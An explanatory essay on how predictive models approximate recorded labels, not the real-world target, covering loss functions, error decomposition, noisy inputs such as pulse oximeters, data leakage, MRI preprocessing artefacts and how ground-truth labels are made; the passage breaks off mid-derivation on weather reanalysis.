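# Predictive models, their inputs and ground truth: why a learned relationship can miss its real-world target

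## What does a predictive model approximate?

A predictive model is a rule, usually a computer program, that takes recorded facts about a case and returns an estimate of something unknown about it. A spam filter takes the text of an email and returns a probability that the email is spam. A hospital risk score takes a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results and returns a probability of some illness. In supervised machine learning, which covers most such models, an algorithm derives the rule from past cases whose records contain both the facts and an answer.

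The recorded facts are the model's inputs, or features, written X. The target, Y*, is what users want to know, and the label, Y, is the answer in the records. Training produces a function f that turns inputs into predictions, and f(X) is the learned relationship. Even for a spam filter, the target and the label can differ slightly, because the user wants to know whether an email is unwanted and the label records whether someone clicked "spam". In other models, the target and the label are different kinds of thing. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists models that predict the cost of medical care when users care about medical need, re-arrest when they care about recidivism, and supervisors' reviews when they care about job performance. A label that stands in for a different kind of target is called a proxy label.

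Common usage in the field blurs the distinction. The *Glossary of Common Terms and API Elements* for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, defines "target" as the y column that a programmer passes to the training routine, and gives "ground truth" and "label" as other names for it. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines ground truth as "Reality", with the example of whether a student graduated within six years. Someone who reads both could easily conclude that the y column is reality. That is nearly right for graduation, which a university's registry can confirm, but not for medical need. It is safer to use "target" for Y*, "label" for Y, and "ground truth" for whatever set of labels somebody has decided to treat as correct, whether or not they are.

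### What training converges on

A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the label. The training algorithm adjusts the model f to reduce the average loss over the training set, a collection of labelled cases. A model can fit the peculiarities of those cases and do worse on new ones, so developers set aside other labelled cases as a test set and measure the finished model's loss on them.

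Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described a prediction project from his years as a consultant. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to forecast ozone levels in the Los Angeles Basin 12 hours ahead. The inputs were more than 450 weather variables, and the label was the next day's ozone reading. The project used the first five years of data for training and the last two for testing. It failed because the final model raised too many false alarms.

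A predictive model approximates the rule that would make the fewest mistakes across the whole population using the same inputs. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates this by predicting the sex of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on their shells. If one could count every abalone, the best rule would be to predict the more common sex for each number of rings. Most abalone with seven rings are male, so the rule predicts "male" for seven rings. Repeating this for every ring count gives a simple threshold: male up to eight rings, female from nine. No rule that uses ring counts alone makes fewer mistakes, but this one still makes many because the numbers of males and females are close at most ring counts. In practice nobody can count the whole population, so a model learns from a sample and only comes close to the best rule.

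Counting mistakes is one choice of loss. For numerical predictions the usual choice is squared loss, (f(X) − Y)². Take 100 patients who arrive at a hospital with a fever, and suppose the records list 30 of them as having a certain illness (label 1) and 70 as not having it (label 0). If fever is the only input, the model must give all 100 patients the same number, c. The average squared loss is then 0.3(1 − c)² + 0.7c². Predicting 0 costs 0.30, predicting 0.5 costs 0.25, and predicting 0.3 costs 0.21, which is the minimum. The general statement, for cases whose inputs have the value x, is

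If a model predicts the value c for cases with input x, its expected squared error is E[(c − Y)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (c − m(x))², where Y is the target and m(x) = E[Y | X = x] is its average among cases with that input. The variance term doesn't depend on c, so the error is smallest when c = m(x). A model trained to minimize squared error therefore approximates the average target value for each input.

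E means the average, Var means the variance (the average squared distance from the average), and the bar means "among cases with". The variance does not depend on c, and the second term is zero when c equals m(x). So with enough data and a flexible enough class of functions, training under squared loss moves f(X) towards m(X), the average label among cases with the same inputs. When labels are 0 or 1, that average is the share of 1s.

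m(X) is a regularity in the records of one population over one period. If the hospital used to test only its sicker feverish patients and now tests all of them, the share recorded as ill might rise from 30 to 40 per cent with no change in anybody's health, and the best predictor of the label would change too. It would also change if people with mild fevers stopped coming in. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* defines generalisation as success on fresh cases from the same data-generating process that produced the training set, so a model that generalises in this sense may still fail in another population or period.

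Other losses lead to other summaries of the labels. Under absolute loss, |f(X) − Y|, the best prediction is the median label. In an example from Google's glossary, five predictions miss by 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1, so the total absolute loss is 8 and the total squared loss is 16. The miss of 3 accounts for 3 of the 8 but 9 of the 16. Because squaring gives large misses more weight, a few extreme labels pull the best prediction under squared loss, the mean, towards them, but they hardly move the median. If the loss is proportional to the size of the miss but penalises one direction more heavily, the best prediction is a quantile, such as the value that 90 per cent of the labels fall below. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) works out which families of loss go with which summary, and recommends that anyone who asks for a single-number forecast specify in advance either the loss or the summary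 they want.

Zero-one loss counts each miss as 1 and each hit as 0, so the best prediction under it is the most probable label. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives an example in which the label equals x with probability 0.8 and −x with probability 0.2. The best prediction is x under zero-one loss and 0.6x under squared loss, a value that the label never takes. Since 70 of the 100 feverish patients have the label 0, the best prediction under zero-one loss is "not ill" for all of them, which would not give a doctor their risk of illness.

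Models that output probabilities often train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. For the feverish patients the optimum is 0.30, the same as under squared loss, because both losses are strictly proper. The expected value of a strictly proper loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the actual ones, and *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) proves that the best predictor is the same under all such losses. Changing the loss may change the summary that a model approaches, but it is always a summary of Y, because none of these formulas includes Y*.

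### The error against the target

Users care about the distance between f(X) and Y*, and for squared loss a little algebra splits that distance into parts. Write m*(X) = E[Y* | X] for the average value of the target among cases with the same inputs. This is the function that training would approach if every label were right. Add it and subtract it:

f(X) − Y* = (f(X) − m*(X)) + (m*(X) − Y*).

Now square both sides and average over new cases. The cross term drops out, because among cases with the same inputs the first bracket is a constant and the second averages zero. This leaves

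E[(f(X) − Y*)²] = E[Var(Y* | X)] + E[(f(X) − m*(X))²].

The first term on the right is the irreducible error. Patients with identical inputs do not all have the same illness, and no function of those inputs can tell them apart. Only different inputs can reduce it: a blood test might, provided the recorded results are sound. The second term is the model's distance from the best possible predictor of the target, and it has two sources:

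f(X) − m*(X) = (f(X) − m(X)) + (m(X) − m*(X)).

The gap f − m is a failure to learn the labels as well as the inputs allow. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) gives the standard division of a model's squared error against the recorded outcome into irreducible variance, squared bias and estimation variance. The last two cause the gap. Bias comes from choosing a function that is too rigid or of the wrong kind, and a better model class reduces it. Estimation variance comes from having only a sample, and more data reduces it. Reducing bias can increase estimation variance, so, as Shmueli shows, a "wrong" model with less to estimate can sometimes predict better than the correct one.

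The gap m − m* is the difference between the average label and the average truth, and neither remedy reduces it. A million more records from the same hospital, labelled in the same way, would give a more precise estimate of m but would not bring m closer to m*. Closing the gap requires better labels, or knowledge from outside the data about how the labels go wrong.

Suppose we add 100 patients without fever to the 100 feverish patients. Of the feverish patients, 40 are ill, but the records list only 30. Of those without fever, 10 are ill, and the records list 10. Suppose also that training has gone perfectly, so that f equals m.

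| | Fever | No fever | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Really ill | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Recorded as ill | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Best label predictor, m | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Best target predictor, m* | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Squared error of m against the target | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.170 |
| Irreducible part | 0.240 | 0.090 | 0.165 |
| Part due to the labels | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

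The entry 0.250 is 0.4 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.3 − 0)², and the irreducible 0.240 is the variance 0.4 × 0.6. The labels account for 0.005 of a total of 0.170, about 3 per cent, but even this small share can matter. The model understates the risk of feverish patients by a quarter, so if the hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk exceeds 0.35, it will send home all 40 ill patients in that group.

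f − m and m − m* can have opposite signs, so their squares do not simply add. A half-trained model that predicts 0.35 for feverish patients is closer to the truth than the best label predictor, but only by luck, and further training would remove this advantage.

A test set will not reveal the problem if its labels come from the same records. The predictor m has a squared error of 0.150 against those labels, and m* has 0.155. The test therefore ranks m first, although it is the worse predictor, and understates its error, which is actually 0.170 for patients.

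Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls the assumption behind such tests the "label-matching" conception of accuracy, under which a model is fully accurate if and only if its outputs match every label in the test set. Tal objects that a decision tool's accuracy depends on both how well the model predicts the benchmark and how accurate the benchmark is, and that label-matching measures only the first. Guerdan and colleagues make the point by distinguishing a prediction model, which maps inputs to an estimate of the label, from a measurement model, which connects the records to Y*. Every decision-support tool has a measurement model, even if its developers never wrote it down. In the fever example, the unwritten measurement model is Y* = Y. Held-out data can test the prediction model but not the measurement model,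 because the data don't include Y*.

### Measures of performance

For yes-or-no outcomes, published evaluations often report measures other than squared error. The common ones are calculated from four counts, which Google's glossary illustrates with 477 tumour predictions. Of the 19 cases with a tumour, the model flagged 18 and missed 1. Of the 458 cases without one, it wrongly flagged 6 and correctly did not flag 452.

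Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model flags, here 18 of 19, or 95 per cent. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag, here 452 of 458, or 99 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 18 of 24, or 75 per cent. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, but only one tumour per thousand people, it would fall to about 7 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is 98.5 per cent in this table, but a model that never flagged anyone would still reach 96 per cent.

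All of these depend on a threshold, because the model outputs a number between 0 and 1 and a person decides how high it must be to flag a case. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An example in Google's glossary ranks six positive and six negative cases by score. The positive case ranks higher in 32 of the 36 possible positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

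A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.30, about 30 per cent should turn out positive. A model can have a high AUROC and poor calibration because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks cases, and halving every prediction leaves that ranking unchanged.

Each of these measures depends on whether "positive" refers to the label or the target. In the fever example, m is perfectly calibrated against the labels, but 40 per cent of the patients to whom it assigns a probability of 0.30 are ill. m and m* have the same AUROC because both rank feverish patients above the rest. That AUROC is 0.66 when computed on the labels and 0.70 when computed on the target. Imperfect labels can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and in this example they make the squared error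 look too good and the AUROC too poor.

### Predicting and explaining

A predictive model needs only an association between its inputs and the outcome, so it is a mistake to read its learned relationship as an account of causes. Fever, for example, helps to predict illness, but bringing down the fever with a drug does not by itself cure the disease. Shmueli defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as applying a model or algorithm to data to predict new observations. In explanatory work, the function f is supposed to represent a causal theory, so researchers build it from the theory and worry most about bias. In predictive work, f is a tool built largely from the data, and researchers will give up some theoretical correctness to reduce error on new cases.

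Shmueli traces the split between explanatory and predictive modelling to measurement. Theories concern constructs, such as trust or well-being, that researchers must infer from measurable variables that represent them imperfectly. An explanatory modeller has to justify the link between the constructs and the variables. A predictive modeller can work with X, Y and f alone, and so could easily overlook the real-world target, Y*.

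Breiman described nature as a black box that takes in inputs x and produces responses y. He estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians assumed some simple mechanism inside the box, fitted it to data and drew conclusions from the fitted coefficients. He objected that such conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", and may be wrong if the model imitates nature poorly. He proposed treating the box as unknown and judging a model by how closely its output matches nature's for the same case. This test is sound when y is nature's output, as an ozone reading more or less is. When y is a diagnosis code or a supervisor's review, a person or institution has decided what to record, so the model approximates both nature and those decisions.

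Predictive accuracy also doesn't identify a single account of how the data were produced, because models with different forms can have nearly the same error. Breiman gives the example of choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and usually many of them come within 1 per cent of the lowest error, but they lead to different conclusions about which variables are important. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, from different random starting points, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

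Breiman still thought that an accurate black box gives more reliable information about nature than a transparent model that predicts badly. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) defend a careful version of this view and resist Shmueli's sharp distinction between explanation and prediction. They concede that the individual weights of a neural network usually correspond to nothing in the world. But the model as a whole approximates features of the distribution of Y given X, and researchers can use suitable methods to learn about those features from the model. Their running example uses records from Portuguese schools, where grades range from 0 to 20. A one-variable linear model associates each extra point in Portuguese with 0.77 extra points in mathematics. A neural network that uses all the recorded attributes reduces the mean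 squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, but its weights can't be interpreted in this way.

This seems right, within limits that Freiesleben and colleagues state explicitly. Without further assumptions, these methods recover only associations, so the figure of 0.77 does not estimate how extra language lessons would affect a pupil's mathematics. The grades are also proxies, which the imagined researcher chose to represent language and mathematical skill, so the drop from 16.0 to 8.9 measures an improvement in predicting grades. How much of that improvement carries over to skill depends on how the schools assigned the grades, and the model has no information about that.

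## What can the inputs tell a model, and when do they mislead it?

The neural network for the Portuguese schools used every recorded attribute and still made sizeable errors. Better training might reduce them, but not below the irreducible error, which depends on what the schools recorded. Inputs can also do harm, for instance by including information that nobody will have at prediction time.

### Identical records, different outcomes

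The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well a very rich set of inputs could predict life outcomes. Its data come from a long-running study that used interviews, home visits and psychological tests to follow thousands of families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams worked with 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit, the household's material hardship and eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers gave the teams these outcomes for half of the families. They withheld the other half, using part of it for a leaderboard during the contest and the rest to score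 the final entries.

The score was R², the fraction by which a model reduces squared error compared with predicting the training average for everyone. A model that does only as well as the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. With thousands of variables, the best entries reached about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression on four variables did almost as well and beat many of the entries. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

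The choice of method made little difference. For every outcome, the two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. All the teams learned from the same training half and could have missed the same relationship, so their similar results don't show that they had reached the limit of what the inputs contain. The outcomes were also self-reported, so some of the unexplained variation may come from errors in the labels.

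In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) went back to 40 of the families to find out why prediction had failed. They focused on grades, for which the best R² was 0.19, and chose many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction. Some of the misses came from events after age nine, which the inputs didn't cover. The father of a girl they call Bella died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella's schoolwork collapsed. A boy they call Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working unsupervised in the basement, where he often played video games. The study asked for his grades during that term, and he reported an average of 1.75 on a four-point scale, against a prediction of 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

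Other misses involved facts the survey could have collected but didn't. Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning and grandparents whose address placed her in a better school's area, and her average of 3.75 beat the prediction of 3.04. The survey did ask Hennessey the relevant question, but the answer options were too coarse. At nine she said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes called the police. The model predicted 2.71, as it might for any child with a somewhat distant mother, but she reported 1.25.

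These interviews show that each source of error exists, but they can't show how large it is. Almost any bad school year can be explained in hindsight, so Lundberg and colleagues kept the child's grades from the main interviewer, although a second interviewer knew them and asked questions at the end. The interviews also didn't reveal any small set of extra variables that would have greatly improved the predictions for everybody.

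Adding many inputs makes a model harder to estimate from a small sample. The teams had 12,942 inputs and 2,121 training cases. Even if each input had only two values, there would be 2 to the power 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even with only 1,000 inputs, a linear model that includes all their pairs has 500,500 coefficients to estimate. More inputs would lower the irreducible error, but they could increase the error from learning on a small sample by more than that. Where the labels are biased, an extra input can even move predictions away from the target.

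Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short horizons, or where an earlier value of the outcome is a good guide to the later one. They leave open what government and company records might achieve. When missing information limits a model's predictions, a held-out test set correctly shows that the predictions are poor, but not how much of the error is irreducible and how much a better model or a larger sample would remove.

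### Noise in the inputs

Most recorded quantities contain some error. Suppose the recorded value is X = X* + U, where X* is the real quantity, just as Y* is the real outcome, and U is random noise that averages zero. Suppose also that the outcome follows a straight line, Y = a + bX* + e, and that U is unrelated to both X* and the leftover variation e.

The slope that least squares finds when it fits Y to the recorded X is Cov(X, Y) / Var(X), where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Since U and e are unrelated to everything else, the only part of Cov(X, Y) that survives is b Var(X*). The noise does add to the denominator, because Var(X) = Var(X*) + Var(U). So

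fitted slope = b × Var(X*) / (Var(X*) + Var(U)).

If the real quantity has a variance of 4 and the noise in its measurement has a variance of 1, the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so a true slope of 2 appears as 1.6. Statisticians call this regression dilution, and more data does not correct it.

The weaker slope of 1.6 misstates how Y changes with X*, but it is the best slope for predicting Y from noisy readings, because an unusually high reading is probably high partly by chance. In this example, the noise adds 3.2 to the squared error when the slope is 1.6. Changing the slope to 2 while the readings stay noisy would raise the added error to 4.

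Input noise becomes a problem when its amount changes between development and use. A team that develops its model with precise research instruments will find a slope of 2, and a test set from the same instruments will show no extra error. If clinics then use the model with cheaper devices whose noise has a variance of 1, the extra error is 4, and retraining on the clinics' own readings would reduce it only to 3.2. A held-out test set includes the error from noise that is present in both development and use, but not the error from noise introduced later.

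The formula also assumes that the noise is the same for everyone, which is not true of pulse oximeters. These clips shine light through a finger to estimate the blood's oxygen saturation, which a laboratory can measure directly in a sample from an artery. Records from the University of Michigan Hospital for January to July 2020 contain both values, taken within ten minutes of each other, for patients on supplemental oxygen. When the oximeter read 92 to 96 per cent, the arterial value was below 88 per cent in 88 of 749 measurements from Black patients (11.7 per cent) and in 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6 per cent). In intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the shares were 17.0 per cent for Black patients and 6.2 per cent for White patients.

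A later study, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* summarised for clinicians, covered more than 128,000 paired readings from over 26,000 intensive-care and surgical patients at three US academic centres. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients were again significantly more likely to have low arterial oxygen despite a normal oximeter reading.

Suppose a model has to estimate the probability of dangerously low oxygen, and its only input is that the oximeter read between 92 and 96. In the Michigan data, 187 of 3,527 measurements were below 88 per cent, so the best single estimate is 5.3 per cent. That estimate is perfectly calibrated for all patients taken together, but it is less than half the actual rate among Black patients and well above the rate among White patients.

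A test set exposes the gap only if somebody calculates the results separately for each group and the labels come from arterial blood. If the hospital's records define low oxygen by the oximeter reading, the input and the label share the same error, and the test will not detect it. Adding race as an input would correct the average for each group, but this is a crude fix because self-reported race is only a rough guide to skin pigmentation. The readings also separate low from adequate oxygen less well for Black patients, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.89 in the Michigan data. A better sensor could improve that separation, but shifting every estimate in a group up or down cannot, because it leaves the ranking of patients within the group unchanged.

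### Leakage

Missing and noisy inputs make a model worse. Another problem is leakage, which makes a model look better than it is. Leakage usually means using information in training or testing that would not be available at the moment of prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it more broadly as any spurious link between inputs and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data, and they distinguish eight types.

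Four of these let the test cases influence the model before the test. Researchers may have no separate test set, or they may choose inputs that work well on all the data, including the test cases. The same case may appear in both the training and test sets. Researchers may also process all the data together before splitting it. For example, they often deal with a rare outcome by copying or imitating the rare cases until there are enough of them. If they do this before the split, they will put near-copies of training cases into the test set.

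Another type is an input the model should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included drugs for high blood pressure. The model could score well by recognising patients a doctor had already diagnosed, which does not help with a new patient. Deciding whether an input is legitimate requires knowledge of the setting. The same difficulty arises when a hospital sepsis model has treatment orders among its inputs.

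In the remaining three types of leakage, the test cases differ from the cases that the claim is about. A forecasting model may be tested on data from before its training period, so it has already learned from later events. Images from one patient may appear in both the training and test sets, although the claim concerns new patients. Or the sample may leave out the hard cases, as in a study of autism diagnosis that excluded borderline children. This sampling bias overlaps with the wider problem of patterns that do not hold from one place to another, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count it as leakage.

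In the reviews their survey collected, researchers had examined the methods of their own fields and found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had 648 papers from 30 fields. The broad definition of leakage inflates that total slightly, since three ecology papers are listed for sampling bias alone. AI Snake Oil's newsletter post *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* argues that the total is still a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers they sample. That is plausible, but the list does not support any single rate. One review of legal prediction found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Reviews may also be more likely in fields where someone already suspected problems.

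Kapoor and Narayanan then reanalysed one field, the prediction of civil wars. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and those same four had leakage. In one, by Wang, the leakage came from imputation, which means filling in missing values with estimates. Wang had reused a dataset that somebody had already imputed without keeping training and test cases apart. In the published results, the complex model's AUROC was 0.14 higher than that of logistic regression. Correcting the error reduced the difference to 0.01. In the other three papers, correcting the errors removed the advantage altogether.

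A held-out test set can't be relied on to reveal these problems, because in most of these cases the test set itself is flawed. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, a write-up of the civil war study, reports that the errors could be found only in the papers' code, not in their text. Even a clean test set may give an imprecise estimate of performance if it is small. Another of the 12 papers reported an AUROC of 0.85 from test data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the 95 per cent confidence interval at 0.66 to 0.95.

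### Inputs that change between development and use

A model can also receive the right inputs in the wrong form, which does more damage when nobody knows about it. The mismatch is obvious with the MNIST images of handwritten digits, an example Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) mention in *Position*. Researchers in the 1990s shrank these images from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28 because computers were slow. Thousands of digit classifiers now accept only the small size, so anyone who uses one must shrink new images first.

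Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit data crimes*, studied a case of this kind in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scanner records a grid of spatial frequencies, which a mathematical operation called the Fourier transform turns into an image. Recording the whole grid is slow, so researchers develop algorithms that reconstruct the image from part of it. To test an algorithm, they hide most of a complete grid and compare the reconstruction with the image from the full grid.

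Few public databases contain raw grids, but many contain finished images, so researchers often download the images and reverse the Fourier transform to make "raw" data. However, commercial scanners commonly enlarge an image by padding the edges of the grid with zeros. Later processing replaces the zeros with artificial values, so the synthetic grid looks complete even though the real measurements occupy only its centre. Sampling schemes usually take more points from the centre than from the edges, so the algorithm gets a larger share of the real measurements than researchers think. In one simulation, the scheme kept 17 per cent of the whole grid, but with the scanner's usual twofold padding it kept 24 or 38 per cent of the real measurements, depending on how strongly it favoured the centre.

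Shimron and colleagues measured the effect by applying the hidden processing to raw data from knee scans, then training and testing three well-known algorithms on each version. Twofold padding lowered the reconstruction error by between 26 and 42 per cent, although no algorithm had improved. JPEG compression had a similar effect. At the default JPEG setting, the deep-learning method's error was 30 per cent lower than without compression, while the images looked much the same. The reference image had been compressed in the same way as the input, so the measured error did not include what compression had removed.

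The often-cited drop of up to 47 per cent comes from a different experiment, in which Shimron and colleagues tested networks that they had trained on processed data. They ran each network on processed and unprocessed versions of the same test set. The network trained with twofold padding performed 47 per cent worse on the unpadded version. Högberg and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a drop on newly collected MRI data. The patients, scanner and anatomy were identical in both versions, so only the preparation of the data could have caused the difference. The experiment measured image quality, not how many injuries a radiologist would miss, and the test set was small, with 122 image slices from seven people.

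An ordinary held-out set from the same database would have hidden the problem, since its images would have gone through the same processing. The paired test exposes it but requires at least a few raw measurements. Some researchers reply that processed data are good enough for comparing algorithms with each other, because every algorithm gets the same artificial advantage. Shimron and colleagues partly agree, but they object that papers also report how much an algorithm shortens the scan, and readers compare that figure across studies. A team using processed images might claim a tenfold speed-up when the real one was only twofold, and a more careful team working from raw measurements would then struggle to publish its smaller figure.

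## What counts as ground truth, and who decides?

In the MRI experiments, compressed images served as the correct answers even though compression had removed part of what the scanner measured. Someone decided to treat them as correct, and every set of labels depends on similar decisions, even when the labels come straight from an instrument. The term "ground truth" makes these decisions easy to overlook.

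### From aerial reconnaissance to machine learning

Machine learning took the term "ground truth" from remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. In *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, Woodhouse (2021) traced this use to documents on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964, now in the CIA's online archive. One defines ground truth in a footnote as determining the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors. The requirements in another include hourly weather reports from the day before the flight, photographs of the targets, airport logs and an analysis of all exposed materials. Civilian researchers were using the term by 1965. By 2021 it had appeared in about 6,000 articles on remote sensing and more than 27,000 in other fields, mostly computer science and engineering.

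In a 1972 NASA report, Roger Hoffer wrote that the term "ground truth" had fallen into disfavour, partly because errors in data collection had sometimes made the "truth" false. He preferred "surface observations".

Woodhouse would keep the term "ground truth" only for clear-cut categories, such as the crop in a field, which a person standing there can identify. Quantities such as albedo, the share of incoming sunlight that a surface reflects, are harder to settle. Weather stations in Greenland measure albedo over at most 346 square metres, while one pixel of a common satellite product covers about 214,000 square metres. Researchers flew a camera drone over the area and found that the stations overestimated the albedo of the whole pixel by up to 10 per cent. Others had treated the station readings as ground truth and attributed the difference to satellite error. A climate model requires the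 average over a large area, so the satellite reading is the better label for that purpose.

Sometimes the target has no single definition. Foresters have at least seven ways to turn the heights of individual trees into one "canopy height", and the results for the same stand can differ by several metres. Someone has to choose a definition before a satellite estimate of canopy height can be right or wrong.

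### How people make labels

Even instrument readings, which seem to leave the least room for choice, depend on somebody selecting the instrument, its location and how often it records. The typical error is the one in Greenland, where the reading is accurate for something slightly different from the target. Gaps in coverage cause another kind of error. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of "fresh" impact craters on Mars that counted a crater as fresh only if the archive also held an earlier image of the same spot without it. Some recent craters probably had no earlier image and so counted as "not fresh". A model that receives only the later image has no input showing whether an earlier one exists. If it correctly classifies such a crater as fresh, the test marks the answer wrong.

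People also choose the categories. In another Mars project that Högberg and colleagues discuss, investigators trained a model to sort the surface into 14 terrain types, and it reached 74 per cent accuracy. They then grouped the same pixels into five broader classes and trained a new classifier, which reached 92 per cent. The second model could score higher without being better at identifying terrain, because right answers stay right after the merger and confusing two types that now share a class no longer counts as a mistake. Random guessing among equally common classes would also score 20 per cent with five classes, compared with 7 per cent with 14.

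Which figure is right depends on the use, which in this case was choosing a landing site for a rover. If loose sand could trap the rover and the five-class scheme grouped it with firm sand, the 92 per cent would not measure how well the model detected that danger. If planners only had to tell sand from bedrock, many of the mistakes behind the 74 per cent could not affect their decision. Both figures also weight every pixel equally, while planners would care most about hazardous ground that the model classed as safe.

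Many medical datasets use an expert's interpretation as the label. The makers of the dataset choose the experts, what they see and which answers they may give. The typical error is inconsistency. Radiologists disagree with each other, and the same radiologist may read a scan differently the second time. Methods for combining such imperfect readings need their own assumptions. Restricting the answers can also remove uncertainty from the labels. A popular mushroom dataset, based on a field guide, labels mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous" and does not record which ones they were. This rule is sensible for people picking mushrooms to eat, but a model that correctly predicts that one of these mushrooms is edible will be marked wrong.

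Label definitions may change while experts are working. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021), a study of labelling teams that included experts, found three patterns, which it calls principled, iterative and improvisational design. A dataset may also stay in use for lack of an alternative. Jaton (2023), in *Groundwork for AI*, followed a consortium that built a benchmark for predicting neoantigens, molecules on tumour cells that a patient's immune system might attack. According to Högberg and colleagues, the benchmark's accuracy was somewhat contested, but it remained in use because it was the only working one for the task.

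For labeling tasks that need no special training, dataset makers can use a crowd. They choose whom to recruit, what to ask and how much agreement to require. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from Flickr and other websites, about 49,000 paid workers from 167 countries checked whether a given concept was present in an image, and the dataset's makers kept images on which enough workers agreed. The typical error in crowd labeling is to treat a real difference of interpretation as a mistake. For example, people may reasonably disagree about whether a sentence is positive or negative, but a majority vote does not record that disagreement.

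Administrative records cost little to obtain because an institution has already produced them for its own purposes. The institution chose what to record, and staff in different hospitals may use the same code differently. A model trained on these records can therefore learn recording habits instead of what users care about. In *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, Vasquez (2026) tested models that assign subject labels to scientific documents, using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and equals 1 for perfect predictions. For fine-grained subjects, the score was about 0.54 when the reference labels came from routine indexing and about 0.03 when they were independently verified. The models' rankings of possible subjects still contained some useful information, so the low score does not mean that they had learned nothing about the documents.

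In a simulation, researchers know the right answer because they set it themselves. For example, researchers have inserted artificial nodules into real lung images to test how well people and models find them. They choose what the nodules look like, and the typical error is that the nodules look unrealistic. A model might find every artificial nodule and still miss real ones that look different.

### Weather forecasts and their reference data

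In weather forecasting, a single label combines measurement and simulation. Machine-learned models now match or beat physical models on most headline scores, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 papers. One such model, GraphCast, beat the main physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

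Most of these models learned from ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF produces. A reanalysis begins with a physical model's short forecast for every point on a global grid. Data assimilation then adjusts that forecast towards observations from stations, balloons, ships and satellites, and the result becomes the starting point for the next forecast. Repeating this over decades of old observations, with one fixed version of the model, gives a record without gaps. Where observations are sparse, the record consists mostly of the physical model's output. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026) points out that systematic errors then pass into the reanalysis. ECMWF's operational analysis, which provides the starting point for its daily forecasts, also only approximates the true state of the atmosphere, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons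 of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026).

A little algebra shows how errors in such a reference affect a score. Write u = Y − Y* for the error in the label. Then f(X) − Y = (f(X) − Y*) − u, and squaring and averaging gives

E[(f(X) − Y)²] = E[(f(X) − Y*)²] + E[u²] − 2E[(f(X) − Y*)u].

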